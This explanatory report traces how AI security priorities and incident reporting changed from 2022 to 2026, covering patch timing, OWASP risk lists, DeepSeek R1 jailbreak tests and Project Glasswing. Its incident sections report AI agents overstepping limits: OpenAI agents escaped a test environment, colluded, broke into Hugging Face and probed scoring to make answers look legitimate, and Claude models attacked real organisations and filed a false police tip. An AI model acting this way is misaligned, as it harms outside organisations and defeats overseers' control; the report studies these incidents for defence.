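After a flaw in BeyondTrust's software became public in February 2026, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. If a company installs updates once a month, the chance that its next update falls within four days of a disclosure is only about 13% (4/30), so it needs a way to install urgent fixes outside its normal schedule.

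The average time from disclosure to exploitation can mislead because recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. Suppose that every year, half of the flaws that attackers exploit are first exploited 10 days after disclosure, and the other half after 200 days. The true average stays at 105 days. An analyst who looks only at flaws disclosed in the past month will see only the fast half and calculate an average of 10 days, which looks like a tenfold acceleration. A fairer measure is the share of flaws exploited within 30 days of disclosure, among all flaws disclosed at least 30 days ago.

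Investigators can also miss the first attack or find it months later, so the latest year of zero-day counts is usually the least complete. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its 2025 figures might not reflect all zero-day exploitation and could change as past incidents came to light.

With more than 300 disclosures a day, no team can treat each one as urgent. Abdullahi recommends prioritizing them by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected machine and the likely effect on the business. The company with the email assistant would therefore fix a moderate flaw that attackers were already exploiting on its internet-facing login page before a critical flaw on an isolated test machine. Flaws in its firewall and remote-access equipment would also rank high, since 14% of the flaws exploited between January and August affected security appliances and other devices at the edge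 of a network.

### Incident databases and reporting duties

AI incidents have no equivalent of CVE. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and relies mostly on press coverage. Its editors group reports about the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. MITRE has a scheme through which organisations share anonymised accounts of incidents with one another.

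A database built on news coverage will include many incidents in which a chatbot embarrassed a well-known company, but few in which an agent deleted files at a small one. The 14% of data-loss incidents that Palo Alto Networks traced to outside AI tools would rarely appear in it, because companies have little reason to publicise them.

Two US states have made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Both deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, so neither shortens the time it takes to notice one. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on physical injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer whose model broke into another company without hurting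 anyone could argue that it didn't have to report the incident.

Changes in reporting can look like changes in the number of incidents. Suppose 200 serious incidents happen every year. If developers report 5% of them one year and 20% the next, recorded incidents rise from 10 to 40 although nothing has got worse. If incidents then double to 400 while the reported share falls from 20% to 5%, recorded incidents fall from 40 to 20. New York's deadline could cause recorded incidents to jump in 2027 even if the actual number stays the same.

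METR documented dozens of cases in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' or users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. A complete log would also show how many incidents a company reviewed before choosing which to publish.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

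In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training, which the rules forbid |
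| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 9 July | The agents take their first action against Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

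Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts connected the signals. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). OpenAI learned that its own agents were behind it 11 days after the first action and almost eight weeks after the signs in May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

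Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model, and the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A database editor who filed the case that day would have recorded an attack by unknown criminals or spies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

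Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. To reconstruct the attack, it had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

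The explanation for the attack changed within weeks. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that OpenAI's scoring program never ran the check the agents were trying to get past, so the break-in had no effect on their scores.

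OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that its models had never solved. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on only six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the investigation did not cover the missed signs in May. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents.

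OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

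OpenAI had used such monitoring elsewhere, but not on these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the same incident.

### What other developers found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it covers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

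The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, although in the most serious case Claude had obtained several hundred rows of data from a working database. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, while an older one, Claude Opus 4.7, continued.

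The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which nobody noticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set of runs the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as severe.

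In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but in September it called Claude's actions misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

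Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to the company's tests. A classifier now monitors for models that try to escape the test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October, Anthropic published less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They include models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, withheld the organisations' names and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

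One of those organisations, the Philadelphia police, came forward. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police could not have known what the tip was until Anthropic told them.

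Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, according to a headline in The Record. Martin lists Meta among the developers whose models reached real systems over the summer. AISI has reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so outside evaluators have this problem too.

### From single cases to rates

A well-documented incident, like a successful red-team attack, proves that something can happen but not how often. After July, developers can no longer assume that agents will stay inside a test environment unless told to leave, or that separate agents will not work together. Any estimate of how often such incidents happen depends heavily on what people count.

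Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no hacking task. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and an open internet connection.

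Even that rate would apply only under the test conditions. In OpenAI's tests, the agents had reduced safeguards and extremely large reasoning budgets, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A company therefore can't use the July incident to estimate how likely its email assistant is to break into another firm.

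### What counts as an AI attack

Incident counts also depend on which cases are labeled "AI attacks". In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance, and that hijacking it was the only new part of the theft. In his view, the other steps needed no AI. A count of all thefts involving AI would include this case, but a count of attackers who use AI might not. Because the theft was worth $6.3 billion, the decision to include it could dominate a year's estimate of the losses AI causes.

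A database could avoid forcing the choice by recording separately whether the attacker used AI, whether the attack went through the victim's AI system, and whether an AI system acted without instructions to attack that target. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported belongs in the first category. The Binance theft, on Segal's account, belongs only in the second. The intrusion at Hugging Face belongs in the third.

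## How priorities changed from ChatGPT to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next three years companies, developers and governments changed which AI risks they prioritized. Documents from those years are the best evidence of what people worried about, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

### AI security before ChatGPT

AI security used to focus mostly on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "fraudulent" and "genuine". In an evasion attack, someone alters an input until the classifier puts it in the wrong category. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks, such as cropping the page, masking part of it or stretching a company's logo. A fooled classifier may let a fake page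 through, but it can't send emails or open files.

Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for evasion attacks and ordinary software flaws, and the company's early publications had a similar focus. According to a 2023 Microsoft account, it released Counterfit, a tool that automates security tests of AI systems, in 2020 and a framework for assessing AI security risks in 2021. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity.

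### Microsoft's red team and Bing Chat

Microsoft had access to GPT-4 months before the public did. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft and OpenAI, says Microsoft became aware of the model in October 2022. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, said in a company interview that she had learned of it that summer.

More than 20 Microsoft employees, from fields including law, policy, engineering and security, first tested GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards. They looked for as many kinds of failure as possible and interviewed national security specialists who had tried the model. More than 50 employees then tested Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on GPT-4, in weekly rounds. They began with a list of known risks but found new ones in the finished product.

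Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, and users soon reported hostile replies. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* cites a post from 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support site that complained of "rude" responses from the chatbot. Microsoft was reportedly testing Bing Chat in India and Indonesia at the time, a week before ChatGPT came out. The post does not show whether the red team knew about the problem.

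A chatbot can be rude without being attacked or exposing data, so a traditional security team would not have looked for rudeness. Microsoft combined its security testers with researchers who studied social harms. By July 2024, the group included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, according to Ray in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*.

In 2021 the team focused on application security. By 2024 it was increasingly testing for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, while still looking for ways to steal data or run an attacker's code. About three-quarters of the products it tested were applications, plugins and assistants, and the rest were models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

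Microsoft also charted the yearly shares of operations that tested for security flaws and for harmful content, but the early percentages are based on few operations. DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024, while the total since 2021 was just over 80 by October 2024. If the team spread its 2024 work evenly over the year, it ran only about 25 operations in the previous three years combined, or about eight a year. A single operation could therefore shift a year's percentage by 12 points.

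The amount of security testing can also grow while its share of operations shrinks. If the team had looked for security flaws in only half of its 2024 operations, that would still be about 33 operations, more than it ran in total over the previous three years.

### Outside testers and government institutes

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 System Card* says that more than 50 took part, while the Frontier Model Forum gives the number as 41. Cybersecurity was only one of their 13 main fields of expertise, which also included chemistry, education and healthcare. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model.

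One tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked the model how someone might launch a cyberattack on military systems. She had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to", but she found that the answers became considerably safer during testing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was not vastly better at hacking than earlier models but could make some steps of an attack cheaper, including social engineering.

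OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers had probably influenced what they found. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought its recruitment favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

Governments also began with a broad view. The UK and the US announced their AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In July 2024, NIST published its generative AI profile, a voluntary guide to managing the technology's risks. It suggests just over 200 actions and covers 12 risks, including information security, false statements, harmful bias, intellectual property and environmental effects. The profile doesn't rank the risks, so a company with a small budget still has to decide which to address first.

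Official priorities narrowed in 2025. In February the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name, becoming CAISI. Both governments moved in the opposite direction from Microsoft's testers, who had moved from security towards a wider range of harms.

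### From pasted secrets to agents' permissions

Companies first worried that their own staff would put confidential data into ChatGPT. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices after engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. Samsung was concerned that it could not easily retrieve or delete data held on another company's servers.

A ban is hard to enforce when employees can use a chatbot on their own phones. AI developers gave companies an alternative by selling business versions of their chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and promised not to train its models on customers' business data. Many companies could then allow approved tools instead of banning them all. This reduced the risk from employees pasting secrets into chatbots, but a contract with the supplier does not stop an outsider from hiding instructions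 for the chatbot in an email.

Security specialists already knew about that risk. In October 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, described an attack in which instructions on a web page cause a model to delete the user's emails. OWASP said there was no foolproof way to prevent such attacks within the model. It advised developers to give models as few permissions as possible and to require the user's approval before the system sends or deletes an email.

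That advice would still suit the email assistant. It became more urgent in 2025 because more companies gave models tools and permissions, but specialists had described the danger two years earlier. In a spring 2024 OWASP survey, data privacy was still the leading concern, according to Malware News. Steve Wilson, who leads the project that ran the survey, was surprised that security people also wanted more advice on safety and bias.

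In June 2025, Axios reported that boards were commonly demanding plans to adopt AI across their companies, even when legal and compliance teams were hesitant. This made it harder for security teams to refuse AI altogether, and more of their work was deciding what it could access. Staff were also still sharing sensitive data with outside chatbots in 2025, despite bans and approved-tool lists.

### The OWASP lists

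OWASP publishes top-ten lists of software risks, and its list for applications built on language models has had three main editions. O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes how Wilson started the project in spring 2023. He used ChatGPT to summarise research on the subject, showed it part of OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a similar one.

Wilson expected perhaps ten other people to be interested. By July, almost 500 had joined the project's main discussion channel, according to Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023). Contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and reduced them to ten over several rounds of voting. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that the US health department cited an early draft in its guidance.

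The table compares the three editions. OWASP published the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. A dash means the risk had no entry of its own.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Poisoned data or models | 3 | 4 | 5 |
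| Denial of service, later unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Overreliance, later misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| System prompt leakage, later hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Disclosure of sensitive information rose four places in the 2025 edition. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine (*OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*) that developers often assumed models would protect private data, even though models had repeatedly failed to do so. He said supply-chain risks had been mostly theoretical when the first list came out, but there were now real examples of poisoned models and datasets.

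Two new entries reflected changes in how companies built their applications. One concerned retrieval-augmented generation, which many companies had begun to use. In this method, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The software often searches using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An attacker who can tamper with the stored embeddings may influence the answers. The other entry concerned the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. OWASP (2024) explained that many developers had wrongly assumed these instructions would stay secret.

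Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. It rose from eighth to third over the three editions. This rise is the clearest sign in the lists of the move from chatbots to agents.

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking, because each entry that rises pushes another down. Unsafe handling of output fell from second to tenth, even though the 2026 edition widened the entry to cover more kinds of attack. Contributors chose the 2023 and 2025 entries by vote, so those rankings also reflect opinion. Several of the 2025 edition's first sponsors sell AI security products and benefit from a popular list of AI dangers, though this does not show that they influenced the order.

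### The 2025 list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 people contributed and that reviewers included representatives of NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and named examples for six of them.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
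|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its role | – |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a component the agent uses | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Written instructions lead the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
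| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted material changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents | – |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | – |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve harm | – |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own or conceals what it does | Replit |

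Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that these were "not theoretical risks", but some of the examples came from researchers. For instance, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, before anyone was known to have used it to attack customers. The evidence for the tenth entry became much stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The OWASP list resembles Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, but the two are not independent. Microsoft's taxonomy cites earlier OWASP work on threats to agents, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team helped review the OWASP list. The resemblance shows that specialists shared a way of describing the problem, which is weaker evidence than two teams reaching the same ranking separately.

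### What incident data changed in 2026

For the 2026 edition of its language-model list, OWASP (2026) checked the vote against records of real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 cases from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

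Prompt injection stayed first on OWASP's list, although the incident data alone would have removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count could also be low because victims don't notice injections, or because databases record only the stolen data and not how the attacker got it.

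OWASP also can't have just taken a weighted average of ranks. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data, the best position outside the top ten. Its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti says the two sources fully agreed on disclosure of sensitive information. If both put it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as the size of each risk's vote, or adjusted the result by judgement.

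Misinformation showed the widest gap in the other direction. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it came near the top in the incident data. A wrong answer in a chat may only mislead its reader, but an agent may act on it. Teams relying on the vote alone would probably have overlooked this risk.

### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

ChatGPT drew attention to what language models could do. The release of DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025 raised questions about who could get a capable model and who could control its use. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several tests, charged much less and let anyone download the model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

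The first security worry was where DeepSeek stored data. The company stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' information in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, and Australia banned its products from government devices a few days later. The security company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

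These problems concerned DeepSeek's own service. A company that ran the downloaded model on its own servers would not send its data to China but would still depend on the model's safeguards. In late January 2025, Cisco tested R1 with an automated jailbreak method on 50 harmful requests, and all 50 succeeded. The success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

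With 50 successes out of 50, the true success rate for similar requests could be as low as 94%. The test therefore showed a large difference between R1 and o1-preview, but not that R1 was weaker than Llama. A company that planned to put R1 in a customer chatbot would have needed to add its own filters. The result was less useful for judging the threat from determined criminals, who could train away the refusals of any open-weight model.

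Downloaded models raised a supply-chain concern because they are components from outside companies. A buyer can't check a model's billions of parameters for hidden behaviour by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. Somebody could also publish an altered copy under a familiar name. The concern predated R1, since OWASP had moved supply-chain risks up to third place two months earlier, but R1 gave security teams a prominent case to consider.

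Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of the security company Mandiant, thinks foreign model launches may have improved trust in American developers, according to a headline in ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption*.

R1's test results are now out of date. In September 2025, CAISI found that a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, and by late 2026 both the attackers using ARTEX and the defenders at Hugging Face had turned to Chinese ones.

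### How to read the 2025 surveys

In a 2025 survey of security leaders and practitioners by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, 72% called attacks related to generative AI their top IT risk, and 48% wanted a "strategic pause" to adjust their defences, ITPro reports. More than a third said the technology was moving faster than their teams could manage.

Cobalt also compared executives and vice-presidents with hands-on staff:

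| | Leaders | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about long-term threats such as adversarial attacks | 76% | 68% |
| Concerned about near-term problems such as inaccurate outputs | 36% | 45% |
| Likely to consider changing their defence strategy | 52% | 43% |

The differences make sense, because leaders plan for future threats while practitioners deal with wrong answers at work. But ITPro gives neither the number of respondents nor the full questions. If each group had 100 people, the eight-point gap in the first row would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so there might be no real difference. Each group would need about 240 people for an eight-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

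The wording of the question matters too, because people can easily say they would like a pause when nobody is asking them to delay a product or give up a budget. The answer choices can also shape the results. The four leading concerns ITPro reports are disclosure of sensitive information (46%), model poisoning or theft (42%), inaccurate data (40%) and leaked training data (37%). Prompt injection is not among them, though it is first on every OWASP list for language-model applications. Respondents may have worried about it less, or it may not have been one of the answer choices.

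Companies that sell security products have a reason to ask people about their fears and to publish the most alarming answers. Cobalt, which sells security tests, reported that a third of respondents were not regularly assessing their language-model systems. That figure could be accurate, but it also advertises Cobalt's tests. The people who answer such surveys may already be customers or have an interest in the subject.

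Even sincere concern is weak evidence that people have changed what they do. Cobalt's records of its penetration tests are more useful. Its customers had fixed 69% of serious flaws across all types of test, but only 21% of those in language-model systems. These flaws were the least likely to be fixed, even though many people said generative AI was their top risk.

That gap doesn't prove neglect. Some AI flaws have no complete fix, and a customer may have to wait for the model's developer to act. Customers have also had less time to fix recently found flaws. The figures may not apply to other companies, because those that pay for penetration tests may be more careful than most.

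Cobalt's customers left 79% of serious language-model flaws open. They fixed the rest in an average of 19 days, the shortest time for any type of test, but that average excludes the flaws still open. If, for example, 21 flaws took 19 days to fix and another 79 had already been open for 200 days, the average age of all 100 would be about 162 days. Cobalt could check whether concern had led to action by following the same customers for another year and reporting how many of the open flaws they had fixed.

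## How priorities changed after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, less than fifteen months after DeepSeek let anyone download R1, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company first wanted safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, especially those related to hacking.

### A model for selected defenders

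Before Claude Mythos Preview, AI developers mostly limited misuse with refusals, filters and account bans, and ordinary customers could use their best models. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also restricted who could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could scan their own code and open-source projects.

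Anthropic intended the programme to give defenders a head start, since it expected other companies to develop similar models soon. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme could also earn Anthropic money.

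The first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic acknowledged this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Smaller companies would therefore rarely qualify, although they would benefit when a partner fixed software they used.

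Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations were in the programme or joining it at the time. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking work. Glasswing members moved into one of these levels.

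### What the participants found and fixed

By late May, the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may have put more time or money into the second search.

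Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) published these totals for all its Claude models on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
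| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, or one in 60 of the possible ones. Patching was slow mainly because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, explain it to the maintainers and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, though many reports were also recent. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

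Companies can patch code they own faster than volunteers can patch the libraries they maintain, because companies can assign staff to the job. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's claims

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

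Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of the flaws it had found. It said at the launch that more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. But without the details, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim when the headlines appeared. Confidentiality agreements at first also restricted what its Glasswing partners could say. OODA Loop's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed this rule about a month later.

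Anthropic's partial answer was a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and even a slight change to the text produces a different string. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the details once it is safe to do so. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered the finding. A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious. It also does not prove when Anthropic found the flaw, because the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records.

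About five months into the programme, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's headline figures. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

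Part of the rating gap could come from how Anthropic chooses what to report. It prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, so flaws that Claude rated too low are less likely to reach the ledger than flaws it rated too high. Still, a team that uses a model to find flaws should not rely on the model's severity ratings alone to decide what to fix first.

Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings were real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Even if the ordinary bug counts as real, a model that is right 90% of the time would produce three or more false alarms in five findings less than 1% of the time. But Garrity chose curl because its result stood out, and one project is weak evidence about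 the other 679 on Anthropic's list.

Later evidence supports much of Anthropic's warning. Independent tests by AISI showed a large advance in hacking ability, and maintainers have published advisories for hundreds of the flaws. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models at turning known flaws into working attacks, although Anthropic supported the benchmark's development. The claim Schneier disputed, that the model was better at finding flaws, has less support because few public tests gave several models the same code and budget.

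The restriction probably provided less time than the announcement suggested. GPT-5.5, which matched the first tested version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks, became available to developers 17 days after Mythos Preview launched. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By October, Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to the newer Claude Mythos 5.

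### Official advice from April to December

Two British ministers responded to Mythos Preview within eight days in an open letter dated 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials certification, and follow NCSC advice. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed scheme for basic protections. They also recommended the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks.

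The letter says these are the same measures the government already recommended against ordinary attacks, because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. The ministers used the new test results to argue for urgency. They wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, while AISI's published February estimate for hacking was 4.7 months. Over a year, that is the difference between eightfold and nearly sixfold growth.

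Officials also described the results inconsistently. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed. A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. For a board that received both letters, AISI's evaluation was a better source than either.

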